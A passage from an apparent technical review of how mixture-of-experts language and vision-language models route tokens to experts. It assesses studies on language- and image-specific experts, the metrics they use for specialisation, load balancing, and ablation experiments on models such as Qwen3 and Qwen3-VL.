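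Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, suggest why script might matter less in the middle layers. Only part of the hidden state $h$ can affect the router's scores, $W h$. They split the hidden state into that part and the rest, at right angles to each other:

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

In Qwen3, $W$ has 128 rows, so $h_{\text{vis}}$ covers at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions. Information in the other dimensions adds nothing to any expert's score in that layer.

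In six models, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a token's language, identity and position from $h_{\text{vis}}$ and from $h_{\text{blind}}$. In every layer, this information was mainly in $h_{\text{blind}}$. It was almost absent from $h_{\text{vis}}$ in the middle layers but present there in the earliest and final layers. Because $h_{\text{blind}}$ is so much larger, it would contain more information about almost anything, so the change in $h_{\text{vis}}$ across layers is better evidence than the difference between the two parts. That change matches the U-shaped profile of routing divergence, but it doesn't show whether routing in the outer layers follows language or token identity, because $h_{\text{vis}}$ contains information about both in those layers.

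Ye and colleagues also followed about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of GPT-OSS-20B. They grouped tokens that had the same top-scoring expert in every one of those layers. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese word for blood lipids. Shared script or tokens can't explain groups that combine English with Chinese. But all three languages have plenty of training text, so the same may not hold for languages with less, such as Bengali.

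### The same token in different contexts

If routing depended only on tokens, a word would go to the same experts wherever it appeared. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested this with a thousand pairs of English sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, sometimes in one sense and sometimes in two, such as "carry" for camping gear and for sound. They counted the experts that the two occurrences share, $o$, and corrected for chance:

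$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts the router selects and $N$ is the number available. A score of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means the selected experts are the same. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average.

In all six models, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, routing overlap was higher when the word had the same sense, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. In a second experiment, which changed the word but kept the rest of the sentence, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserved more of the routing than replacing it with "notable". The effects are statistically clear but only a few hundredths on this scale.

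*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that in the first layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the word "apple" activates largely the same experts in everyday text as in text about code, but the overlap is smaller in later layers. Context therefore affects routing, especially after the first few layers. Neither study compares the same word in different languages, so they test the effect of meaning and subject rather than language. In the first layer, where the token largely determines the route, a "Bengali expert" may only be an expert for Bengali tokens.

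### Why exclusivity depends on the sample of languages

Adding Assamese to a sample can turn a Bengali-exclusive expert into a shared one, and swapping one language for another can reverse which of two experts counts as exclusive. For example, Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.4 and ten languages, which include a close relative of French but none of Swahili.

Suppose expert A is active on 30% of French tokens, 24% of Spanish tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the other eight languages. Its French ratio is 0.30/0.78, or 0.38, so it counts as shared. Expert B is active on 30% of Swahili tokens and 3% of tokens in each of the other nine. Its Swahili ratio is 0.30/0.57, or 0.53, so it counts as exclusive.

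If we replace Spanish with Zulu, a relative of Swahili, and expert B is active on 24% of Zulu tokens and expert A on 3%, the two experts' labels swap.

| Languages compared | Expert A, French ratio | Expert B, Swahili ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, including Spanish but not Zulu | 0.38 (shared) | 0.53 (exclusive) |
| Ten, including Zulu but not Spanish | 0.53 (exclusive) | 0.38 (shared) |
| Eleven, including both | 0.37 (shared) | 0.37 (shared) |

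The two experts behave the same way towards their main language and its relative. A count of exclusive experts therefore partly measures how few related languages the sample contains for each language.

Each unrelated language also adds a little to the denominator, so the same threshold is stricter in a study with more languages. If expert B had 3% activity in every other language, and none of them were related to its main language, it would stop being exclusive once the sample reached 16 languages.

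Khandelwal and colleagues avoid this second problem by taking the two languages that activate an expert most often and subtracting the lower frequency from the higher. In the original sample, the gap is 6 percentage points for expert A and 27 for expert B. Adding more unrelated languages wouldn't change either figure, but adding a close relative would. The gaps in their own model are small. At a threshold of 2 points, no expert in the last two layers qualified for Hindi, the language they used to select experts for Marathi. With any measure, researchers could include a relative of every language and repeat the count, leaving out one language at a time.

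### Useful controls

Two samples from the same routing distribution differ by chance, so researchers can split one language's text into halves and use the divergence between them as a baseline. With 128 evenly used experts and 1,000 independent selections in each sample, the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.05 bits, and it is roughly inversely proportional to sample size. Real samples would be noisier because neighbouring tokens often have similar routing. Researchers can also identify exclusive experts on one half and check them on the other, which guards against experts that qualify by chance.

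Reporting tokens per character would show how finely the tokeniser splits each language. If the figure is high, an expert may be responding to fragments of words. Tokens per sentence of parallel text is a fairer comparison between scripts, because a Chinese character carries more content than a Latin letter. The number of tokens per sentence also affects the baseline, since a language that needs more tokens for the same sentence provides more routing selections and so a less noisy estimate.

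Transliteration changes the script and tokens of a text but keeps its words and grammar. If an expert stayed active on Bengali written in Latin letters, Bengali script couldn't be what activated it. A drop in activity would be harder to interpret, because the model has probably seen little Bengali in Latin letters and may understand it less well. Testing on Serbian would reduce this problem, since people regularly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin.

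The reverse control compares languages that share a script, such as Urdu and Arabic or Swahili and English. If an expert serves only one of the two, script alone can't explain it, though tokens still could. To rule out tokens, researchers could log the routing of words that two languages spell the same way, such as "gift", which means poison in German, or "pain", which means bread in French. If the tokeniser gives such a word the same token in both languages, any difference in routing must come from the context. This would extend Olson and colleagues' design from word senses to languages. Because the word's meaning also changes, the test would need a further control, such as names or borrowed words that mean the same in both languages.

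### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

Even with these controls, "language" might be the wrong kind of explanation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, and not from the router. The simplest form of their argument is an inequality for two tokens:

$$\|W h_1 - W h_2\| \le \|W\| \, \|h_1 - h_2\|$$

If two hidden states are close, their expert scores must be close too, whatever the tokens mean. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this claim that focuses on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and check it on web text in five models. They also compare 100 sequences of web text with 100 of mathematical text, and find that sequences with more similar average hidden states use experts more similarly.

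The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use. The data support only sufficiency, because the paper also reports that very different hidden states sometimes activate similar experts.

If Bengali and English tokens have different hidden states, the router can separate them, but we still need to know whether the hidden states differ because of script, tokens or grammar. Ye and colleagues' classifiers address part of this question by testing which information can reach the router.

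The geometric account also suggests how load balancing could suppress specialisation by language. Suppose each hidden state in a batch is $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and the $\xi_t$ average out to zero. When scores are small, the average softmax weight of expert $i$, whose row in the router's matrix is $w_i$, is approximately

$$\bar{p}_i \approx \frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{E}\left(w_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} w_j \cdot \mu\right)$$

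Using all experts equally requires the bracket to be zero for every expert. The common part $\mu$ must then add the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which experts are chosen. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick apply this argument to subject matter, but it also applies to languages. If a batch contains only Bengali, whatever marks the text as Bengali is part of $\mu$, and balancing pushes the router to ignore it. In a batch of several languages, it is part of $\xi_t$ and can still affect routing. This would explain why Zoph and colleagues' model, with its small balancing groups, didn't separate languages.

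The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Routers suppress the common direction in GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity Mini, which used a bias instead. The two models' training algorithms also differed, so the balancing method may not explain the difference.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that expert use is hard to interpret at a finer scale. They ran 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of use. Solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models had an overlap of about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model. Some of this overlap could be chance, since two random sets that each contain half of all experts would overlap by a third. Still, the source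 of a text seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it solves. Studies of languages should therefore keep style and source constant as well as content.

Their one comparison of languages is small. They prompted Ling-mini, an instruction-following model, to solve competition problems in different languages, and also tested pairs of prompts that differed in concept or style. Expert use within each pair was nearly identical while the model processed the prompts, but once it began generating answers, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others. Bandarkar and colleagues measured divergence only on input text, so their late-layer results may not apply when a model answers in Bengali.

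### Experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) question specialisation more directly in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains and logged routing in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The most used experts were largely the same in every domain, with an average overlap of about 87% in each model. In the representative layers they list, two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the total routing weight. In layer 46 of Qwen3, for example, three of the 128 experts received 51%.

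The concentration is surprising, since developers trained these models to spread tokens evenly across experts. This is probably because Wang, Xu and colleagues log only the last token of each question by default. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way, so the concentration may largely reflect which experts process the end of a prompt.

The common experts seem to matter. When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed them in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one. More than a third of questions then received no answer. They did not test suppressing other experts, chosen at random or by frequency of use, so part of the damage might come from suppressing any heavily used experts.

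Two other papers disagree about what individual experts do. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that the 20 features that best predict each expert's activation span many unrelated topics. Herbst's *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Either description could fit an expert that handles mostly one language, since Bengali text, for example, can include both unrelated topics and narrow tasks.

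*The Illusion of Specialization* tests domains, not languages, and routing could still differ substantially between languages that share a common group of experts. If two languages each had 51% of their routing weight on the same three experts, in the same proportions, and shared no others, their Jensen-Shannon divergence would still be 0.49 bits, about half the maximum. The common group may also not be common to all languages. Wang, Xu and colleagues find that words such as "the", "a" and "in" repeatedly activate some of its members in at least three of the nine domains. An expert that handles English articles and prepositions would be active in every domain of an English test, but could still be used only for English.

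## Routing statistics for images and text

Some developers assign experts to images or text by rule, but routers can also learn to separate the two. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an early report of this, *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022), and records routing in three current models that read images and answer in text.

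Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has the same layer and expert layout as the text model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kimi-VL-A3B has 26 mixture-of-experts layers with 64 experts each, six of them active, plus two always-on experts. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128 experts each, eight of them active, plus one always-on expert. As with languages, the number of specialised experts in these models depends on how researchers count them and which inputs they compare.

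### Counting experts when most tokens come from images

Ge and colleagues ran 600 questions about images through the models. An image can take up to 1,280 tokens in Qwen3-VL, far more than a typical question, so image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1.

This imbalance distorts the most obvious measure, the fraction of an expert's tokens that are text. Suppose an expert receives 1% of the image selections and 1% of the text selections in its layer. It specialises in neither modality, but it processes 18 image tokens for every text token. Only 1/19 of its tokens, or about 5%, are text, so it looks like an image expert.

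If $P_I$ and $P_T$ are the expert's shares of all image selections and all text selections in the layer, its raw text share on these prompts is

$$\frac{P_T}{P_T + 18\,P_I}$$

Ge and colleagues report a balanced text share instead, which gives the two modalities equal weight:

$$\frac{P_T}{P_T + P_I}$$

In Qwen3-VL, 60% of all experts have a raw text share below 5%. A raw share of 5% corresponds to a balanced share of about 49%, so this figure shows little more than that image tokens are routed to these experts at a higher rate than text tokens.

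A low balanced share still doesn't show that an expert processes many images. Ge and colleagues therefore call an expert vision-exclusive only if it meets two conditions:

$$P_I > 10\,P_T \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_I > \frac{1}{E}$$

To meet the second condition, an expert must receive more than an even share of image selections (0.78% with 128 experts). Text-exclusive experts meet the same conditions with images and text swapped. Four hypothetical experts show how the measures differ.

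| Expert | Share of image selections | Share of text selections | Raw text share | Balanced text share | Ten-to-one definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 0.7% | 4.6% | 47% | Neither |
| B | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.8% | Vision-exclusive |
| C | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4.8% | Neither |
| D | 0.1% | 1.5% | 45% | 94% | Text-exclusive |

The raw share makes expert A look like an image expert and expert D look neutral. The balanced share corrects both errors but can't distinguish B from C, even though C receives a tenth as many image tokens as B.

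### How many experts mainly process images

The counts below come from Ge and colleagues. The last column gives the share of image selections that go to the 16 experts images use most in each layer. Even routing would give 12.5% in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and 25% in Kimi-VL, which has fewer experts per layer.

| Model | Experts | Balanced text share of 5% or less | Balanced text share of 95% or more | Vision-exclusive | Image selections on top 16 |
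|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 983 | 89 | 727 (11.8%) | 34% |
| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | 208 | 9 | 144 (8.7%) | 44% |
| Gemma-4 | 3,840 | 292 | 521 | 123 (3.2%) | 73% |

In Qwen3-VL, the 727 vision-exclusive experts receive 24.8% of the router's selections for image tokens and 0.6% of its selections for text tokens in the same prompts. Uniform routing would give them 11.8% of each.

A balanced share of 5% or less implies a ratio of at least 19 to 1, so all 983 experts with such a share pass the ten-to-one test. Only 727 experts are vision-exclusive, so at least 256 of the 983 must fail the minimum-use condition. In Gemma-4, the same subtraction gives at least 169 of 292. The experts that fail this condition lean strongly towards images but process relatively few image tokens.

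Gemma-4 is also the only one of the three models with more text-leaning than image-leaning experts, which fits its narrow routing of images. If image tokens go mostly to a few experts, many others receive almost none, and any of those that receive a normal amount of text will have a text share close to 100%. The experts that receive the most image tokens in Gemma-4 are mainly dual-use. Of the 480 experts in the top 16 of each layer, 396 are dual-use and receive 60% of all image selections, while the 84 vision-exclusive ones receive 13%. In Qwen3-VL, the two groups receive nearly equal shares, 17.7% and 16.5%.

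*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the imbalance between modalities by sampling 3,840 image tokens and 3,840 text tokens. Sorting Qwen3-VL's experts by text share gives two peaks, with 462 experts at 0–5% and 433 at 60–65%. Experts in the first peak favour images much more strongly than those in the second favour text. An expert with a text share of 5% processes 19 image tokens for every text token, while one at 60–65% processes only 1.5 to 1.9 text tokens for every image token.

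Much of the second peak may follow from the first. Every token makes eight selections per layer, so image tokens that select vision-exclusive experts have fewer selections left for the rest. In Ge and colleagues' data, the remaining experts receive 75.2% of image selections and 99.4% of text selections, which gives them a combined text share of 57%. An expert can therefore have a text share slightly above half without being especially suited to text.

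The two studies also disagree on how many experts in Qwen3-VL have a text share of 5% or less, even though both weight the modalities equally. Marsili and colleagues find 462, and Ge and colleagues find 983. The choice of text is a likely reason, because more varied text leaves fewer experts that are used almost only for images. Marsili and colleagues used medical, legal, scientific and mathematical questions, while Ge and colleagues used questions about pictures, which cover a narrower range of language. Ge and colleagues also report that 1% to 4% of expert selections for ordinary text go to the vision-exclusive experts, compared with 0.6% for the text in their image prompts.

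Kimi-VL is harder to explain. Marsili and colleagues find that most of its experts are neutral and suggest that having fewer experts leaves less room for specialisation. Ge and colleagues find that 12.5% of its experts have a text share of 5% or less. If text shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only 5% of experts would fall in that range, so the distribution should have a visible peak there. Gemma-4 has twice as many experts per layer as Kimi-VL but a smaller fraction of vision-exclusive ones, which also counts against the explanation based on expert count.

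The studies used different images and text, which could explain some of the conflict. Running both sets of inputs through Kimi-VL would show how much. Load balancing also affects the number of vision-exclusive experts. When Ge and colleagues switched off Kimi-VL's balancing bias, that number fell from 144 to 53, so the bias creates most of these experts.

### What activates the vision-exclusive experts

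An expert that mainly receives image tokens might process shapes, or it might process any input that doesn't look like ordinary language. Ge and colleagues tested this by presenting 300 concepts in several forms, including ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) as text, the same art as an image, and a written caption.

In all three models, ASCII art given as text reached the vision-exclusive experts at 0.8 to 1.2 times the even rate, far more often than captions did. Routing hardly changed when Ge and colleagues shuffled the characters within each line, which destroys the picture. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between intact and shuffled art was 0.011 to 0.014 bits, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 bits between ASCII art and other kinds of text. They conclude that these experts respond to runs of non-linguistic characters, not to the shapes the characters depict.

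The first half of this conclusion is well supported, because shuffled characters with no picture in them still reach the experts. The second half is weaker, at least for Qwen3-VL. In a four-option test, the model recognised only 31.7% of the intact ASCII drawings given as text, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Shuffling can't remove much shape information from the routing if the model hardly extracts any from the intact drawings. Qwen3-VL recognised 56% of a smaller set of simple ASCII shapes, so shuffling those would be a better test.

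The ASCII result also shows that the label "vision-exclusive" depends on the text used for comparison, just as "Bengali-exclusive" depends on the other languages. In Qwen3-VL, images use these experts at about 2.1 times the even rate. If ASCII art were the only text in the sample, the image-to-text ratio for the group as a whole would be roughly two to one, far below ten to one.

Input format still affects routing. When Ge and colleagues turned the ASCII art into an image, its tokens went to the vision-exclusive experts about as often as tokens from photographs did. Across the three models, image tokens reached these experts at 1.3 to 4.6 times the rate expected under even routing. Image content has a smaller effect. In a test that asks about small objects, patches containing the object reached Qwen3-VL's vision-exclusive experts at 2.7 times that rate, and background patches at 2.3 times.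 Use of both vision-exclusive and dual-use experts rose with the amount of detail in a patch.

Marsili and colleagues tested whether meaning affects routing, using 100 photographs of each of 200 kinds of object. For each kind, they listed the experts that received a minimum number of patches in at least 60% of the images. They compared these lists across all 19,900 pairs of kinds. Kinds that were further apart in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, tended to share fewer experts, with a correlation of −0.38 in Qwen3-VL and about −0.35 in the other two models. For some related pairs, the overlap was highest in the intermediate layers.

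Related objects often look alike, so part of this correlation probably reflects appearance. Marsili and colleagues point to pairs that look quite different but still share many experts, such as jellyfish and sea slugs. Even so, the routing may simply reflect distinctions that the vision encoder has already made.

They also propose a way to label experts without any test images or text. Their method, ExpertLens, takes an expert's row in the router's matrix, $w_i$, treats it as if it were a hidden state and multiplies it by the model's output matrix $U$, which normally turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token:

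$$z_i = U w_i$$

The ten vocabulary tokens with the highest scores in $z_i$ serve as the expert's description. For example, the expert counts as medical if a language model labels at least nine of the ten as medical. This method assumes that a direction in the hidden state means roughly the same thing in every layer as at the output.

For Qwen3-VL, ExpertLens labels 2,768 experts as mathematical, 1,103 as medical and 1,290 as remote sensing (the analysis of satellite and aerial images). The mathematical experts make up 45% of the total, which seems too many. Marsili and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy, and their examples of tokens classed as mathematical include single digits, a bracket and an equals sign.

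The labels predict routing to some extent. In layer 18, the experts in each group were generally most active on data from their own field, although the match was weaker for mathematical text. Marsili and colleagues also trained only the labelled experts, together with the parts of the model that all tokens use. The model then scored 64.6% on mathematical tasks, against 60.8% when they trained a random set of experts of the same size. But when they drew the random set only from experts without the mathematical label, training it worked as well as training the labelled set. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the label identifies the experts that matter for mathematics.

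### Image and text routing by depth

Routing differs between languages most in the early and late layers and least in the middle layers. The evidence for images and text is less consistent.

Ge and colleagues find a divergence of 0.2 to 0.5 bits between image and text routing in every layer of all three models. The lowest value is at least 14 times the divergence between intact and shuffled ASCII art, so no layer routes images and text almost alike. The divergence could still follow a U-shaped curve across layers, but its lowest point would be well above zero. Bandarkar and colleagues normalise their divergences between languages for entropy and Ge and colleagues do not, so comparing the heights of the curves would be misleading.

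This persistent separation is compatible with Wu and colleagues' semantic hub hypothesis, because an image can be closer to its own caption than to an unrelated one even if image tokens as a group are far from text tokens.

In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a profile closer to the one for languages. Their model turns each text, image, video or document page into a single vector that a search system can compare with others. They built it from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and logged routing for 16 samples from each of ten task categories. In the early layers, most active experts mainly served either vision or text. This separation faded with depth as all inputs converged on a small set of experts, then returned in the last layer.

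The kind of input affected this routing far more than the task did. Routing differed about three times as much between sets of examples with different kinds of input as between sets with the same kind, while changing only the task made little difference. Photographs and videos used largely the same experts, but document pages and plain text each had their own routing pattern. Document pages are images full of words, so their separation from photographs suggests that "image" is too broad a category for describing this routing.

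Cui and colleagues state that the specialisation emerges during their own training, in which the model learns to place matching items close together. However, their best-performing version keeps Qwen3.5's router frozen. The hidden states that reach the router can still change, but much of the pattern may come from the original model, so it is uncertain whether this profile reflects what an embedding model needs.

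The rise in the last layer is especially hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues link it to forming the output vector. But that vector is taken from one special token, and the last layer's processing of other tokens can't affect it. The separation between ordinary image and text tokens in that layer may be left over from Qwen3.5, whose last layer had to predict text.

There is a more general reason not to expect image and text routing to diverge in late layers as routing for different languages does. Late layers have to produce words in a particular language, but a model that only writes text never has to produce an image. The experts in its last layer affect only the prediction of the next token, and the model does not use predictions made in the middle of an image. If image and text routing does diverge in that layer, the reason must be different from the one for languages.

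A model that also generates images is therefore a better test. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one from scratch on a trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data. It has 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, with 16 active per token. It generates text one token at a time and images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

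Tong and colleagues classified each expert as text, vision or multimodal according to how often held-out text and images used it. Text experts clearly outnumbered vision experts, the opposite of what Ge and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the different needs of the two modalities, since language benefited more from extra parameters and vision more from extra data in their scaling experiments. However, the models in the two studies also differ in training data and in the ability to generate images, and the studies used different measures, so the reason for the reversal remains unclear.

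In Tong and colleagues' model, text experts dominate the early layers, while vision and multimodal experts become more common with depth. They interpret this as separate processing followed by integration. The increase in multimodal experts fits that interpretation, but the increase in vision experts does not, and it could mean that the late layers need separate experts to produce images. This model and Cui and colleagues' model therefore give some support for the early half of the early-and-late pattern seen with languages, but there is little support for the late half.

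Tong and colleagues also compared the experts their model uses to describe images with those it uses to generate them. The selection rates for the two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. This is good evidence that the same group of experts serves both tasks, but it doesn't show that the model uses each member of the group equally in both. For example, if 200 of the 256 experts received no tokens in either task, and use of the other 56 varied by about 30% around their average, independently in each task, the correlation would still be about 0.90.

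They found little specialisation by stage of image generation either. Across ten noise levels, the standard deviation of each vision expert's selection rate was typically about 15% of its mean, so largely the same experts process an image from the first rough outline to the final detail.

None of these studies matches content across images and text the way parallel text does across languages. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and Marsili and colleagues took their images and text from different datasets. Some of the measured divergence between modalities could therefore come from differences in content. Speech would allow a cleaner comparison, because a recording and its transcript contain the same words. But none of the four studies measures routing for speech or other audio, and Cui and colleagues' model can't accept audio. Wu and colleagues' evidence on sound comes from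 dense models.

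## What happens when specialised experts are removed

In Qwen3-VL, vision-exclusive experts receive about a quarter of the selections for image tokens, but they may be unnecessary because other experts might do the same work. Researchers test this by ablation, removing experts and measuring what gets worse. The results for languages and images seem to conflict. Removing experts exclusive to Bengali seriously damages a model's Bengali, while removing vision-exclusive experts hardly affects its answers to questions about images.

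### Blocking and silencing

Researchers can remove an expert in two ways. They can block the router from selecting it, so that the next expert in the ranking takes its place, or they can let the router select it but leave its output out of the sum.

In the earlier example, four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the top two run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If researchers block the first expert, the second and third run instead, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If they silence it, the layer adds only the second expert's output, still at a weight of 0.27. Blocking tests whether other experts can replace the missing one, while silencing tests whether the layer needs that expert's contribution at all. Blocking also nearly triples the second expert's weight.

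Chen and colleagues block experts for every token. Ge and colleagues use both methods and add scoped ablation, which removes experts only at image tokens or only at text tokens. Let $M_{l,e} = 1$ mark expert $e$ of layer $l$ for removal, and let $t(x)$ be the type of token $x$. If the scope is $T$, blocking changes the scores to

$$\tilde{g}_{l,e}(x) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } M_{l,e} = 1 \text{ and } t(x) \in T \\ g_{l,e}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

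Removing an expert only for image tokens or only for text tokens can show whether the model needs it to process the image or the surrounding text, which an ordinary ablation can't distinguish. Text tokens include both the question and the model's generated answer.

### What to compare an ablation with

Removing almost any large set of experts does some harm. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that switching off random experts had a "non-negligible impact" on Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air. A drop in Bengali performance is therefore weak evidence of specialisation without a comparison set of the same size. Ge and colleagues choose their random controls from experts outside the ablated set, matching the number removed from each layer.

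Removing the same number of experts doesn't always cause the same disruption, however. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a group of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B whose removal makes the model repeat itself and lose its ability to reason. The group stays much the same whether the input is English, Chinese, mathematics or code. A set of experts chosen because they are heavily used could include these experts, which a random set could easily miss.

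A better comparison would also match how much of the routing the ablation disturbs. If $M_l$ is the set of experts removed from layer $l$ of Qwen3 and $p_{l,i}^{(\ell)}$ is the share of tokens in language $\ell$ on which expert $i$ is active, the share of the language's selections that the ablation displaces is

$$R_l^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i \in M_l} p_{l,i}^{(\ell)}$$

Six experts that are each active on 30% of Bengali tokens account for 22.5% of Bengali expert selections in their layer, compared with 4.7% for six experts that are each used at the even rate of 6.25%.

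Another useful control is to remove experts that the same procedure selected for a different target. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* looks for the experts behind a single fact, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Removing experts selected for a different question disrupted the answers only slightly more than removing random ones, while removing those selected for the question itself disrupted them much more. In GLM-4.5-Air, removing each question's own experts left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Chen and colleagues use a similar control when they remove one language's experts and test the model in other languages.

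### Removing a language's own experts from Qwen3

Chen and colleagues block a language's exclusive experts in one window of five layers at a time. The early window covers the first five of Qwen3's 48 layers, the middle window covers layers 22 to 26 (counting from 0), and the late window covers the last five. They test the model on MGSM, a set of mathematics word problems in several languages, and measure language consistency, the share of answers in the language the question calls for.

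| Language | Accuracy, intact | Change, early | Change, middle | Change, late | Consistency, intact | Consistency, late experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8% | −31.2 | −0.8 | −12.4 | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| Swahili | 54.8% | −48.0 | −6.8 | −34.4 | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| German | 88.8% | −3.2 | +1.2 | +1.6 | 86.0% | 12.4% |
| Japanese | 85.6% | −2.8 | +0.4 | −2.8 | 74.8% | 50.8% |
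| Spanish | 92.8% | −0.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 95.6% | 90.4% |
| French | 86.4% | +0.8 | 0.0 | +1.6 | 88.0% | 3.6% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | −5.6 | 0.0 | −2.4 | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| English | 92.8% | −0.8 | −0.8 | +1.6 | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With early experts blocked, the model answers 6.8% of Swahili questions correctly, while its accuracy in Spanish and French hardly changes. Blocking them impairs comprehension, and in the sample outputs the model repeatedly misinterprets the conditions of the problem. It still answers in the right language, and language consistency in Swahili rises by 4.8 points.

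Removing the late French experts has the opposite effect. The model solves the problems as well as before, but only 3.6% of its answers are in French. Chen and colleagues find that answers often switch to a dominant or closely related language. Language consistency also falls on FLORES-200, even though the prompt names the output language, from 90.8% to 13.1% for French, from 95.7% to 21.3% for German and from 99.6% to 46.4% for Bengali. The failure also occurs when the model only has to repeat a text in its original language, so difficulty with translation can't be the whole cause.

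Chen and colleagues say this language mixing is most pronounced in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Their figures support this for Bengali but not for Swahili, whose consistency on MGSM falls by only 5.2 points while its accuracy drops by 34.4. French and German lose more consistency than Bengali does. French and Swahili may differ because a model that switches to English can keep reasoning with its undamaged English experts, while one that stays in Swahili can't. Bengali fits this conjecture only partly, since most of its answers switch language but its accuracy still falls.

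The late-layer accuracy figures are also less certain than the others, because the paper's appendix gives different values for what seems to be the same experiment, with losses of 8.4 points for Bengali, 24.4 for Swahili and 0.8 for French. Both versions show the same general pattern.

Blocking early experts has a much weaker effect on XQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where the average over five languages falls by 3.1 points to 58.3. Greek loses 9.0 points and English 5.0, while Arabic, Russian and Turkish change by less than 1.5. Chen and colleagues call this a substantial degradation that confirms the role of early experts in understanding. The Greek result supports that claim, but the English loss is hard to reconcile with MGSM, where English lost less than a point. XQuAD includes neither Bengali nor Swahili, the two languages with the largest early losses on MGSM.

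### Do the removed experts serve only their own language?

Removing the early experts exclusive to Bengali also lowers Swahili from 54.8% to 34.4%, which suggests that these experts don't serve only Bengali. The seven languages other than Bengali lose 2.7 points on average, but the six besides Swahili gain an average of 0.3. Removing Swahili's early experts lowers Bengali by 12.0 points.

Part of Swahili's loss may reflect its general fragility, since it loses between 2.4 and 7.2 points when the early experts of any other language are removed. Bengali, by contrast, loses at most 0.4 points when the early experts of any language other than Swahili are removed, so some of the experts labelled Swahili-exclusive probably help with Bengali too. The exclusivity threshold of 0.4 allows this overlap. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so these experts may handle text that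 is rare in the training data, whatever its language.

The late experts look more language-specific. On FLORES-200, removing one language's late experts lowers another's consistency by at most 3.2 points. There is a large exception on MGSM, where removing German's late experts lowers consistency in Chinese from 95.2% to 68.4%. This drop doesn't appear on FLORES-200, so it may be specific to mathematical reasoning. The main text gives an average of 95.3% for Chinese on MGSM when other languages lose their late experts, but the seven detailed figures average 91.3%.

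These comparisons show that blocking experts in the outer layers doesn't harm every language equally. But they can't replace a comparison with removing random sets of experts, which Chen and colleagues don't report. French rarely uses the experts exclusive to Bengali, so removing them affects few French selections, and French performance would probably change little whether or not those experts had a specialised function. A stronger control would remove language-shared experts that account for the same share of Bengali selections. If Bengali performance fell just as much, the damage would come from disrupting its routing, whether or not the removed experts were exclusive to Bengali.

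The late-layer result for French is less open to this objection, because general disruption would be unlikely to change the language of nearly every answer while leaving the mathematics intact. But blocking an expert reroutes each affected token to another expert, which may push the output towards English. Chen and colleagues don't test silencing the experts instead, which would help separate the effect of losing the French experts from the effect of their replacements.

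### The weak test in the middle layers

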